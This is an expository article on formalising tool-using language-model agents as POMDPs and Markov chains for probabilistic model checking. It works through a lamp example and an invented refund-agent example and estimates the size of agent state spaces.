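# Modeling language-model agents as POMDPs and the size of their state spaces

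## Agents, hidden states and what a verifier wants to compute

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model picks actions, such as looking up an order or sending a payment, and receives the results as text. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a much older mathematical model of a decision-maker in a world whose true state is hidden. Each action may change that state and returns a clue about it. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought the theory from operations research into artificial intelligence, using a robot lost in an office building as its example. Many papers on language-model agents now routinely use POMDPs.

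Probabilistic models are useful for safety work because an algorithm can use them to compute how likely a system is ever to do something it must not do. Agents already work in customer service, healthcare and software engineering, where a wrong payment or medication recommendation may be impossible to undo. Yet *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found no system that gives a formally grounded safety guarantee for a whole task. The paper defines the problem as deciding whether a plan, the sequence of actions an agent commits to, satisfies a stated safety property. But a language model produces its plans partly at random, so checking one plan does not show that the next will be safe. A verifier should therefore compute the probability, over all possible runs, that the agent violates the property.

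### From next token to agent loop

A language model works on tokens, the short pieces of text that make up its vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. *Mind the Prompt* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard name for this process, auto-regressive generation. Because the draws are random, the same prompt can lead to different answers.

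To turn this into an agent, a surrounding program has to act on some of the text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of available tools and the user's message. The model then outputs either a final reply or a tool call. The program executes any tool call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again, until the model produces a final reply.

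Suppose a customer-service agent can issue refunds, and a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked. The model first outputs a request to look up the order, and the program appends the order record to the prompt. The model then outputs a request to refund 40 dollars, and the program appends the payment system's confirmation. Finally, the model outputs a message to the customer. Only the refund moves money, but everything before it is text that influenced whether the refund would happen.

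Some outputs don't match any tool. In *DORA Explorer* (2026), a parser converts the model's tokens into an executable action and marks whatever it cannot parse as invalid. The prompt's length is also limited, because every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens for one call. Bolin notes that an agent making hundreds of tool calls could exhaust it. Codex therefore replaces a long conversation with a shorter version.

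### Chains, choices and hidden states

Suppose someone presses a lamp's switch once every evening, whether or not it still works. A working switch breaks with probability 0.1 at each press, and a broken one stays broken. This is a Markov chain, a system that moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on the present state. A working switch is equally likely to break at the next press however many evenings it has survived. If wear built up with age, the state would have to include the age, because the state must contain everything that affects what happens next.

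Suppose the person can now choose each evening whether to press the switch or replace it. A new switch works with probability 0.95 and is a dud otherwise. Adding a decision-maker who sees the full state and picks an action at each step turns the chain into a Markov decision process (MDP). The next state now depends only on the present state and the chosen action.

In the final version of the example, the housing is closed, so the person can see only whether the lamp lights. The bulb has a loose contact, so even a working switch fails to light it one time in ten. An MDP in which the agent receives observations like these instead of seeing the state is a POMDP, which has six parts.

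| Part | Meaning | In the lamp example |
|---|---|---|
| States | The ways the world can be | Working, broken |
| Actions | What the decision-maker can do | Press, replace |
| Observations | What the decision-maker can see | Light, dark |
| Transition probabilities | Chance of each next state, given the present state and the action | Press: a working switch breaks with 0.1, a broken one stays broken. Replace: working with 0.95 |
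| Observation probabilities | Chance of each observation, given the action and the state it led to | After a press: light with 0.9 if working, never if broken. After a replacement: always dark |
| Initial distribution | Chance of each state at the start | Working 0.8, broken 0.2 |

Published definitions differ a little. Kaelbling and colleagues add a reward for each state and action, as does *DORA Explorer*, because a planner needs something to maximise. Someone who only wants to know whether the agent ever reaches an unsafe state can leave the reward out. Verification tools tend to use a stricter form in which each state determines its observation. The lamp fits that form if we split "working" into "working and lit" and "working and dark", which makes the list of states longer.

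### History, policy and belief

The history is the record of actions and observations so far, for example press, dark, press, dark. A policy gives the probability of each action after each history. An agent needs memory to act well in a partly hidden world. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that if their robot's policy used only the latest observation, the robot would do the same thing in all corridors that look the same.

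For a language-model agent, the policy is the model together with its prompt and the surrounding program. In their survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) define the policy as a map from histories to probabilities over actions, and add that the actions are mostly generated text. In *Represented but Not Used* (2026), the agent likewise acts on its observation history, not on the environment's state. In the refund illustration, whether the customer is honest is part of the hidden state, and the model receives only what the customer wrote.

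A belief is a probability distribution over the hidden states, given the history. Of 1,000 lamps like the one above, 800 start with a working switch. Pressing every switch once breaks 80 of those 800, which leaves 720 working and 280 broken. The loose contact keeps 72 of the 720 lamps with working switches dark, and all 280 lamps with broken switches stay dark. So 352 lamps are dark, and 280 of those have a broken switch. Seeing a lamp stay dark after one press therefore raises the belief that its switch is broken from 0.20 to 280/352, or about 0.80.

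Kaelbling and colleagues give a slightly richer example. A robot is in one of four squares in a row. The third is the goal, which the robot can recognise, and the other three look identical. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the robot in the opposite direction; at either end, a move into the wall leaves it in place. The robot starts with a belief of one third on each of the non-goal squares. After one move east without seeing the goal, its beliefs for squares one, two and four are 0.100, 0.450 and 0.450. After a second such move, they are 0.100, 0.164 and 0.736. The robot is now fairly sure that it started beyond the goal, although no single observation established this.

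A correctly computed belief contains all the information in the history about the current state, so a planner can discard the history and use only the belief. But a language model takes text as its input, and two histories that justify the same belief may still lead it to different actions.

### Finding a reachability probability

The basic quantity in this kind of verification is the reachability probability, the chance that a run ever enters a given set of states. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a ticket handled by the refund agent is in one of three states: open, closed properly, or wrongly refunded. At each step, an open ticket stays open with probability 0.90, closes properly with probability 0.09, and is wrongly refunded with probability 0.01. A ticket that reaches either of the last two states stays there.

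Write x(s) for the probability of ever reaching a wrong refund from state s. Then:

- x(wrongly refunded) = 1, since the run is already there.
- x(closed) = 0, since no path leads from there to a wrong refund.
- x(open) = 0.90 · x(open) + 0.09 · x(closed) + 0.01 · x(wrongly refunded).

Substituting the first two lines into the third gives x(open) = 0.90 · x(open) + 0.01, so 0.10 · x(open) = 0.01 and x(open) = 0.1. The risk is 1% per step and a ticket takes ten steps on average, so the risk per ticket is 10%.

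Larger chains work the same way, with one unknown for each state that is not a target but can reach one. *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games* (2025) gives the general theorem that these equations have exactly one solution. States that cannot reach a target have to be set to zero beforehand, because otherwise the solution may not be unique. For example, a closed ticket stays closed, so its equation would be x(closed) = x(closed), which any number satisfies.

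When the model includes choices, the answer depends on the policy. Suppose the agent can either handle an open ticket itself, with the probabilities above, or pass it to a supervisor, which closes it properly half the time and otherwise leaves it open. The risk is 0.1 if the agent never asks the supervisor and 0 if it always does. If the agent picks each option with probability one half at every step, the ticket stays open with probability 0.70 and goes wrong with probability 0.005, so the risk is 0.005 / 0.30, or one in sixty. Each fixed policy turns the MDP back into a Markov chain with a single risk. Across all policies the risk ranges from 0 to 0.1, so 0.1 is an upper bound whatever the agent does.

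The policy of a deployed language-model agent is fixed in the sense that the model's weights do not change during a run, but nobody can write down the policy's probabilities by inspection. A verifier must either estimate them or assume the worst case.

### What a model checker takes in and returns

Model checking uses an algorithm to compute whether, or with what probability, a formal model satisfies a stated property. Probabilistic model checking goes back to work on randomised algorithms in the 1980s. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) surveys its later uses, which include airbags, pacemakers, satellites and the Bluetooth protocol. Two widely used tools, Storm and PRISM, take a model and a property written in a formal language, such as "the maximum probability of eventually reaching a state labelled unsafe". The model is usually a short program that generates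 the states and transitions. The tools return a yes or no, or the probability, and often a policy that attains it.

*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the process on a children's board game. Players throw a die and pick fruit from trees, and win if they empty the trees before a raven reaches the orchard. A state records the fruit left, the raven's position and the last throw. A reduced game with two kinds of fruit has 90 states, and best possible play wins with probability 0.571. The full game has about 22,500 states and a winning probability of 0.631.

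They also let each die probability vary by 1/36 around its true value of 1/6. The best achievable winning probability can then be anywhere from 0.43 to 0.80, a much larger effect than that of the players' strategy. Estimating an agent's transition probabilities from samples is likely to cause similar problems, so a solver's exact answer for the model can still be far from correct for the agent.

Storm handles the same game as a POMDP if players can see which kinds of fruit remain but not how many. The model has 22,469 states and only 546 distinct observations. At first, hiding the counts doesn't reduce the players' chance of winning, since they can keep count themselves. Volk and colleagues then let someone secretly steal fruit before the game begins. Players who could see everything would win with probability 0.666, compared with 0.660 for players limited to their observations. The difference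 is small, but the computation takes significantly longer. PRISM also accepts POMDPs, though its *Partially Observable Models* lists a narrower range of questions for them, chiefly the minimum or maximum probability of reaching a target.

All of this assumes that somebody can list the states. Variables in a PRISM model are Booleans or bounded integers, and there is no text type. PRISM's maintainers expect it to handle 10^7 to 10^8 states on an ordinary PC. It has handled some models with 10^10 states or more, including the Bluetooth models, because their regular structure allows a compact encoding.

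*ProgAgent* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) splits an agent's state into the environment, with its databases, files and tools, and the interaction history, to which each action and result adds more text. The three-state refund chain left out the history, so it gave every open ticket the same 0.01 chance of a wrong refund at the next step, whether the customer had just said hello or had spent twenty messages arguing that the rules did not apply. To use a model checker on a real agent, we have to replace all the possible histories with a finite and fairly small set of states. We then need to know when this can be done without getting the probabilities wrong, and how far the computed answer can be trusted when it can't.

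## Writing a tool-using agent down as a POMDP

The definition of a POMDP leaves four things open for a tool-using agent: how much happens in one step, which parts of the software belong to the agent, what an observation contains, and whether the text so far is part of the state. Published papers differ on these points, often without comment. Most of these papers are about reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outcomes. An imprecise formula does little harm in reinforcement learning, because training draws its samples from the real environment. But a model checker has only the formula, and some published formulas don't contain enough information to compute a reachability probability.

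### One step per token or per tool call

A language model produces one token at a time, so the most literal formulation takes one step per token. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) uses this formulation for models that solve mathematics problems. The state is the token sequence so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is that sequence with the token appended. Appending is deterministic, so all the randomness is in the choice of token. The formulation is exact as long as the model calls no tools, because nothing outside the text can then change.

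Tools make the steps uneven, because a response grows by one token per step but a tool's output arrives as a whole block. *Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trains a critic, a network that predicts the eventual reward from the current state. It argues that mixing these two kinds of transition makes the critic's predictions noisier, so it treats a complete response as one action. *CAPO* (2026) gives a reason that also applies to verification, which is that the environment advances once per complete action and not with each token. *Let It Flow* (2025) likewise divides a run at its tool calls, because most tokens have no effect outside the model.

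Treating a whole action as one step loses no accuracy, because the probability of an action is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. If a refund call consisted of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the agent would make the call with probability 0.684. When different strings make the same call, such as a refund of "40" and one of "40.00", the probability of the call is the sum of their probabilities.

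The payment is the same either way, but the exact wording still goes into the context and may affect what the model writes next. The same is true of any reasoning before the call, if the surrounding program keeps it. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, found that agents did consistently better when their earlier reasoning was kept than when it was removed, especially in long searches and software engineering. So a modeller who doesn't count each token as a step still has to include the tokens in the state.

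Token steps do have an advantage in training. Wen, Wan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reinforcing Language Agents via Policy Optimization with Action Decomposition* that the number of possible actions grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 strings of 20 tokens, whereas picking the tokens one at a time takes 20 choices, each among 50,000 tokens.

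They also found that discounting at every token makes the token-level problem differ from the original one. Reinforcement learning usually discounts future rewards by multiplying them by a factor slightly below one for each step of delay. When each token counts as a step, longer actions are discounted more, so the difference grows with the length of the action. A reachability probability involves no discounting, so it is the same whether a step is a token or a whole action, but the probability of a property with a deadline, such as "no wrong refund within ten steps", depends on the step size.

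For verification, then, one step per tool call or message is the better choice. Time in the environment may still advance separately from these steps. In *RetailBench* (2026), where an agent runs a simulated shop, a new day begins only when the agent ends the current one. In most real environments, time passes whether or not the agent acts. A return window can close while the agent is waiting for a customer's answer, so the environment state has to include the time.

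### Where the agent ends and the environment begins

The program that runs a language model's tools and manages its context can count as part of the agent or part of the environment. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (2019) discusses the same choice for a preprocessing step in ordinary reinforcement learning. Many algorithms behave the same wherever the boundary is, but many proofs about them rely on assumptions that hold only for some boundaries.

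*The MiniMax-M2 Series* treats only the language model as the agent. Running tools, trimming the context and reading from memory are all part of the environment. This works even when the program around the model can't be inspected, because the training system can record the context the model receives at each call. A verifier could collect the same records.

*MAGMA-GEN* (Bernat, Grard and colleagues, 2026) draws the boundary between agent and environment further out. Its agent directs a robot and includes both the policy and the internal representation of the history that the policy acts on, which may involve truncation, summaries or retrieval from memory. In *RetailBench*, by contrast, memory is one of the tools, so writing a note is an action like any other.

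The choice of boundary between agent and environment affects a worst-case bound over all policies, but not the risk from one fixed agent, since the same software runs in every case. Suppose the program around the refund agent rejects every refund above 100 dollars. Counting this check as part of the environment gives a much stronger bound, because the bound then doesn't have to cover policies that skip the check. It makes sense to count code that is certain to run unchanged as environment. But a bound that holds "whatever the agent does" then allows for any behavior only from the part counted as the agent, so anyone quoting it should say where the boundary was.

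*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of customer-service agents in which a second language model plays the customer. In its POMDP, the customer is part of the environment. The customer's state consists of its instructions and the whole conversation so far, so the environment's state includes text.

The successor test, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), gives the customer a simulated phone with 30 tools, such as a switch for airplane mode. It models the result as a decentralised POMDP, which has several decision-makers with separate observations. Success rates fell by around 20% when agents had to guide the customer through the repair instead of operating all the tools themselves. If the customer's behaviour follows fixed probabilities, a modeller can treat the customer as part of the environment and keep an ordinary POMDP. A worst-case analysis of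 a hostile customer would have to model the customer as a second decision-maker.

### What one observation contains

*The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) gives an early POMDP formulation for chat models trained on people's ratings of their answers. Each step is one token, and each observation is the history of all tokens so far. The paper doesn't specify what the underlying state contains.

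Papers on language agents from 2024 describe a hidden state that produces text. In Wen and colleagues' model, the observation is a string of tokens that depends on the state. The agent in *Empowering Large Language Model Agents through Action Learning* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) acts on its instructions and the full history of observations and actions. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) adds the initial distribution and the probability of each observation in each state, which many papers omit.

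Whether an observation is the latest tool result or the whole history affects what the state must contain, because the probabilities of an observation may depend only on the last action and the state it led to. A tool result such as "Delivered on Monday" can depend on the order database alone. If the observation is the whole history, it also includes what the customer wrote an hour ago. Two customers with identical orders may have written different things, so the state must then contain the text as well.

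In *Sparsity Is Necessary*, Majumdar (2026) lets the observation depend only on a hidden state and says the observation typically includes conversation history, system instructions and tool outputs. The hidden state must therefore include the conversation. A reader who took the hidden state to be just the database would greatly underestimate the number of states.

A simpler approach is to make each observation the latest result and have the program around the model append it to the context. The environment's state then only has to contain the facts the environment tracks. The policy still has to act on the accumulated context, which some papers' notation doesn't show. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) calls its tasks POMDPs but makes each observation a function of the previous observation and action, so the hidden state doesn't affect it. *AgentGym-RL*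 (2025) makes the policy depend on the state itself, which the agent isn't supposed to see. Both are probably shorthand, but a model checker would use the definitions as written.

### Calling the history the state

Many recent papers drop the hidden state and call the history the state, which turns the POMDP into an MDP. Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, call this the context-as-state convention. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, follow it, as do Li and colleagues in *Turn-PPO*. Its appeal is that a full history leaves out nothing that the agent has seen. (Agents can often manage with much less, which matters later for making the model finite.)

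The transition probabilities are the difficult part. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, define the state of a coding agent as its prompt plus all tool calls and outputs so far. They call the transition deterministic because the next state is the old text with the new action and output appended. The appending is deterministic, but the old text and the action don't always determine the tool's output.

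*Can David Beat Goliath?* (2026) gives the next state a probability of 1 even though each step adds retrieved documents. This is correct if the search covers a fixed collection and always returns the same documents for the same query. It can also be correct for a coding agent if every run with a given prompt starts from the same copy of the files and all commands are deterministic. It is incorrect for an agent that queries an order database while other people are changing it.

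Take two refund tickets with identical text, and suppose that in one of them a colleague already refunded the order yesterday. The agent now checks the payment record. One ticket returns "refunded" and the other "no refund", both with certainty. The state and the action are the same, yet the next states differ, so there is no single right transition probability until somebody supplies the proportions. If 5% of tickets with this text have an earlier refund, the probability of reading "refunded" is 0.05. In general, for a history h, an action a and a result o:

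P(o | h, a) = Σ b(e | h) · P(o | e, a)

The sum runs over all environment states e, and b(e | h) is the belief in e given the history. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses the left-hand side directly, drawing each observation from a distribution that depends on the history and the action. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (2023) defines environments in general this way and notes that the definition is as expressive as a POMDP with infinitely many states. So history can serve as the state, but only with a distribution over the hidden facts. Verification requires writing that distribution down, though training does not.

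The hidden part of the state caused a practical problem for Huang and colleagues. Their method proposes several next actions and keeps the best one. Trying them all would have meant running several copies of the environment at once, because the text doesn't contain the whole state. They considered this too resource-intensive to do at every step, so they had a second model judge individual actions before execution.

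A text-only state also makes it impossible to define some safety properties as a set of unsafe states. For example, the transcript doesn't show whether a payment went to an impostor, so the same history is safe in some worlds and unsafe in others. The database alone isn't enough either, because some violations appear only in the conversation. Yao and colleagues score an agent mainly by comparing the final database with the correct one, and they acknowledge that an agent can pass while breaking a rule, for example by issuing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation.

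| Work | One step | State | What a verifier would have to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert and Calandra | One token | Hidden, contents not specified | The text, since each observation contains it |
| Wen and colleagues | One complete action, which training splits into tokens | Hidden, produces text | The earlier text, since the policy acts on the latest observation |
| Kwok and colleagues | One complete response | Interaction history | A distribution over the hidden facts |
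| Huang and colleagues | One tool call | Prompt, calls and outputs | The chance of each tool output |
| *The MiniMax-M2 Series* | One call to the model | Context given to the model | The files and databases behind the tools |
| Bernat and colleagues | One reply, with or without a robot skill | Physical world, goals, rules and task attributes | The agent's memory |
| Barres and colleagues | One tool call or message | Databases and a log of all interactions | The rule that turns the log into a context |

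### Why a fixed agent and its environment form a Markov chain

Of these formulations, the one from Barres and colleagues comes closest to what a model checker needs, because its state includes both the world and the text. *Stratagem* (2026) similarly combines the conversation and the current position into one state for language models that play games. The general version is a joint state (e, c), where e is the environment state, meaning everything outside the agent that affects what happens next, and c is the agent's context and any stored memory.

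One step then has three parts:

1. The language model picks an action a with probability π(a | c), which depends only on the context and memory.
2. The environment moves to a new state e′ and returns a result o, with probability P(e′, o | e, a).
3. The program builds the new context c′ = U(c, a, o), for example by appending the action and the result, and deleting old text if the context is full.

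To get the probability of moving from (e, c) to (e′, c′), multiply the first two probabilities, and add up the products over every action and result that lead to the new context:

P(e′, c′ | e, c) = Σ π(a | c) · P(e′, o | e, a), summed over all a and o with U(c, a, o) = c′

The sum on the right depends only on the present and new joint states, so a fixed agent in its environment is a Markov chain over joint states, and the equations for reachability probabilities apply to it. If another language model writes the summaries that replace old text, U is random too, and the probability of its output becomes a third factor in the product.

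The derivation requires the joint state to be complete. The model's weights, prompt and sampling settings must stay fixed. If the agent keeps notes between tickets, the memory in c carries over, and a chain that restarts with each ticket will be wrong. If a colleague can refund the same order, e has to include whatever determines when that happens, or the transition probabilities have to account for it.

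The model's state generally needs to include both the environment state and the context. The environment state alone leaves out the conversation, as in the three-state refund chain. The context alone, even with a distribution over the hidden facts, can also be insufficient once the program has deleted text from it, because that text may have affected the environment or given a clue to its state.

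Such a chain can be highly random. In the tests by Yao and colleagues, every run of a task began with the same database and customer instructions, and database changes were deterministic, so runs differed only in the sampled messages and tool calls. GPT-4o, one of the stronger models of 2024, completed about 61% of the retail tasks in a single run, but its chance of completing the same task in all eight of eight runs was only about 25%.

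### The refund agent in full

The retail part of τ-bench has 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and an agent may return or exchange each delivered order only once. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) models τ-bench as a POMDP whose hidden state combines the database with the customer's identity, the preferences revealed so far and the progress of the dialogue. For τ-bench's successor, *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) also includes the customer's goal in the hidden state.

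The refund example resembles these tests but is much smaller, and its numbers are invented. Every ticket concerns one 40-dollar kettle and opens with the same complaint that it arrived cracked. Four facts are hidden from the agent at the start: whether the order was delivered, whether it is still within the return window, whether somebody has already refunded it, and whether the customer is genuine. Each is yes or no, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 initial environment states.

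| Part | In the refund illustration |
|---|---|
| States | The four facts, plus a violation marker that is off at the start |
| Actions | Four tools: look up the order, check the payment record, ask the customer a security question, issue a refund. A final reply ends the run |
| Observations | Order status (four possible results), payment record (two), answer to the question (right or wrong), confirmation of a refund |
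| Transition probabilities | Only a refund changes anything. It sets "already refunded" to yes, and it turns the marker on if the order was already refunded or the customer is an impostor |
| Observation probabilities | Both records are always accurate. A genuine customer answers correctly with probability 0.9, an impostor with probability 0.2. The payment system confirms every refund |
| Initial distribution | Delivered 0.9, within the window 0.8, already refunded 0.05, genuine 0.95, all independent |

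The unsafe states are those with the marker on. The marker is necessary because the four facts are the same after a second refund as after the first. Refunding an undelivered order, or one outside the return window, breaks the shop's rules but doesn't count as unsafe. The payment system issues every refund the agent requests, even one that breaks the rules. In τ-bench, Yao and colleagues built some of the shop's rules into the tools, which return an error when a call breaks them, and left the agent to follow the others.

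For example, a genuine customer might file a ticket about an order that was delivered and is within the window, but that a colleague refunded yesterday. The context begins with the agent's instructions and the complaint. The agent looks up the order and reads that it was delivered and is within the window. This adds the call and its result to the context but doesn't change the environment.

Suppose that, given this context, the language model issues a refund with probability 0.7, checks the payment record with probability 0.2 and asks the security question with probability 0.1. In this run it issues the refund. The marker turns on, and the confirmation added to the context is identical to the one a legitimate refund would have produced. The agent writes its final reply, and the run ends in an unsafe state.

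Just before the refund, the joint state had a 0.7 probability of becoming unsafe at the next step. In another joint state with the same context, the customer is genuine and nobody has refunded the order, so the probability is 0. A model whose state is only the text has to average over such cases. The complaint and the order lookup give no information about earlier refunds or impostors, so the chance that a refund would be unsafe is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0975, and the risk at the next step is 0.7 × 0.0975, or about 0.07.

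That average depends on who sends the tickets. If impostors sent 20% of them instead of 5%, it would rise to 0.7 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.80), or about 0.17, even though the agent's behaviour hadn't changed. The joint-state probabilities would still be 0.7 and 0, and we would only need to update the initial distribution. But each joint state includes a complete context, so there are vastly more joint states than the 16 starting points.

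## Counting the states

The environment in the refund illustration consists of four yes-or-no facts and a violation marker, which gives 2^5 = 32 combinations. Eight of them can't occur, because the marker can't be on without a refund on record. That leaves 24 states, few enough to list on one page.

The number of states is the product of the number of values each variable can take, minus the number of combinations that no run can produce. There may be few enough states to list, a finite number but far too many to list, or infinitely many. An agent's context alone makes for far too many states to list, even when the environment is as small as this one.

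### Contexts

A context is a sequence of at most K tokens from a vocabulary of V tokens, where K is the size of the context window. There are V contexts of one token, V² of two tokens and so on, which makes V + V² + … + V^K in all. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues proved in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) that a language model generating text is a Markov chain whose states are these contexts. Once the context is full, each new token pushes out the oldest one. The proof applies to any model architecture with a finite vocabulary, a finite context window and next-token probabilities that depend only on the context.

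The smallest example has two tokens, 0 and 1, and a context window of three tokens. There are two contexts of one token, four of two and eight of three, so the chain has 14 states. From 01 it can move to 010 or 011. The context 011 is full, so the chain drops the first token, adds a new one at the end and moves to 110 or 111. Every state has two possible successors, so 28 of the 14 × 14 = 196 pairs of states have a nonzero transition probability.

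Zekri and colleagues trained a small neural network on 40 digits, in which each new digit depended on whether the sum of the previous three was even. They then queried the network with all 14 contexts and recorded the probabilities it returned, which gave them its complete transition matrix. A verifier would want such a matrix for a real agent.

Zekri and colleagues estimate that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has about 10^9,632 nonzero transitions between contexts. Each context has one successor for each token in the vocabulary, so there are about 10^9,628 contexts. GPT-3's training data contained about 5 × 10^11 tokens, so training can have covered only a negligible fraction of those contexts.

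Vocabularies now often exceed 100,000 tokens, according to *Qrita* (2026), a paper on faster sampling. A model with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and a window of one million tokens would have 200,000^1,000,000 possible full contexts, or about 10^5,301,030. Including all shorter contexts would increase this count by only about one part in 200,000.

Real agents differ from this chain in ways that have little effect on the count. Replacing a long conversation with a summary, as Codex does, changes the transitions but not the set of possible contexts. A fixed prompt of 5,000 tokens lowers the exponent only to about 5,274,525, because the tokens in those positions never vary. Even if a ticket never added more than 2,000 tokens to the prompt, there would still be about 10^10,602 possible contexts.

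### The environment

The number of joint states is at most the number of environment states times the number of contexts (and times the number of possible memories, if the agent keeps any outside the environment). In the refund illustration, multiplying about 10^5,301,030 contexts by 24 environment states adds only a little over 1 to the exponent.

Realistic environments have much larger state spaces. The τ-bench shop has 1,000 orders, and recording only whether each one has been returned would take 2^1000 states, or about 10^301. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables and of components running in parallel, which *Explicit Model Checking of Very Large MDP using Partitioning and Secondary Storage* (Hartmanns and Hermanns, 2015) calls the state space explosion problem.

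A coding agent can write to a disk. One gigabyte is 8 billion bits, so a one-gigabyte disk has 2^8,000,000,000 possible contents, or about 10^(2.4 billion). A million tokens from a vocabulary of 200,000 fit into about 2.2 megabytes, so for an agent with such a disk, most of the exponent in the state count comes from the environment.

The product overcounts the joint states, because some combinations of their parts never occur. For example, the refund agent's context never contains a refund confirmation when the payment record has no refund. But even if half of the disk never changed, the exponent would only halve, to 1.2 billion.

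### How long the chain takes to forget its prompt

Such a large chain might still be manageable if it quickly forgot where it started, because one long run would then show how the model behaves after any prompt. Zekri and colleagues prove that their chain does settle down eventually. As the number of steps n grows, the probability of being in context j approaches a fixed value π(j), which doesn't depend on the starting context i. They also bound the remaining difference:

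|P(j after n steps from i) − π(j)| ≤ (1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1), for n ≥ K

Here ⌊n/K⌋ is n/K rounded down, and ε is the smallest probability of getting from one full context to another in exactly K steps. The bound shrinks faster when ε is larger.

At realistic sizes, ε is extremely small. After K steps the model has replaced the whole context, and the probabilities of the V^K possible results add up to 1. The smallest probability can't exceed the average, so ε is at most V^−K. The bound therefore falls below 0.01 only after roughly 2.3 × K × V^K steps or more.

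In the two-token example, ε is largest, at 1/8, when both digits are always equally likely. The bound then takes 54 steps to fall below 0.01, although the chain reaches its final distribution after three. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and a window of a million tokens, the bound takes about 10^5,301,036 steps to fall below 0.01, so it is useless in practice.

To compare the bound across models, Zekri and colleagues set ε to 10^−6 in a plot that includes three large language models. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 and a window of only two tokens, ε can't exceed 4 × 10^−10. The plot therefore shows how the bound depends on K, but its step counts don't apply to the actual models.

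A real chain may settle much sooner than the bound guarantees. Zekri and colleagues' small network took about 300 steps to settle at a temperature of 1 and about 30 at a temperature of 2. (A higher temperature setting makes the choice of tokens more random.) At 0.2, the network still hadn't settled after a million steps.

None of this carries over directly to an agent with tools, because parts of its environment's state may be permanent. In the refund illustration, a customer who starts as an impostor remains one, and the violation marker, once on, stays on. The joint chain's long-run behaviour therefore depends on its starting state.

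### Which contexts a run can reach

V^K counts every string of tokens, including gibberish. Which of these strings a run can produce depends on how the program picks tokens from the model's probabilities.

Under full sampling, the program draws from the entire vocabulary, and every token has a positive probability because the network's last step uses exponentials, which are never zero. Zekri and colleagues use this to show that their chain can get from any full context to any other in K steps. An endless run would therefore visit every full context with probability 1, including those in which the model requests a refund for no reason. A reachability probability for text is informative only if runs end, for example with a final reply, or if the property has a deadline.

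A verifier can't ignore improbable tokens. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which implausible tokens together have a 3% chance at each step. Over 500 tokens, the model is almost certain to produce at least one, since 0.97^500 is less than one in a million. It then has to continue from a text that contains that token.

Many programs therefore truncate the distribution before drawing a token. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, typically 0.9 to 0.95. The program then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), top-p sampling with p = 0.9 keeps a single token after "2 + 2 =", but may keep more than 50 after "I enjoy eating".

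Truncation helps a verifier because excluded tokens have probability exactly zero, so removing them from the model causes no error. But the excluded set changes with the context, and a verifier must run the language model on that context to find it. Truncation also restricts only what the language model writes, so customers can still send any text. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) examines how truncation excludes tokens that people would choose.

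Pethkar, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory as a Markov Matrix*, try to count only the contexts that make sense, such as "The cat sat on the mat" but not "Mat the on sat cat the". They argue that only a small number of words, b, can sensibly follow a given text. Using b as the effective branching factor, they estimate that there are about V × b^(K−1) meaningful contexts, each with about b successors.

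Their estimate has several weaknesses as a count of reachable states. They don't measure b, and a single value can't describe both "2 + 2 =" and "I enjoy eating". Nonsensical text can still occur, under full sampling or because a customer pasted it. Tool results contain order numbers and file names, which are much harder to predict than the next word of a sentence. The count also still grows exponentially with the length of the window. Even with b = 2, a window of a million tokens gives about 10^301,035 contexts.

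The next table applies the different assumptions to a single 300-token reply, starting from one fixed context. The last row is greedy decoding, in which the program always takes the most probable token.

| How the program picks tokens | Choices per token | Possible replies of 300 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full sampling, vocabulary of 200,000 | 200,000 | 10^1,590 |
| Top-k sampling with k = 50 | 50 | 10^510 |
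| Effective branching factor of 10 | 10 | 10^300 |
| Effective branching factor of 2 | 2 | 10^90 |
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 1 |

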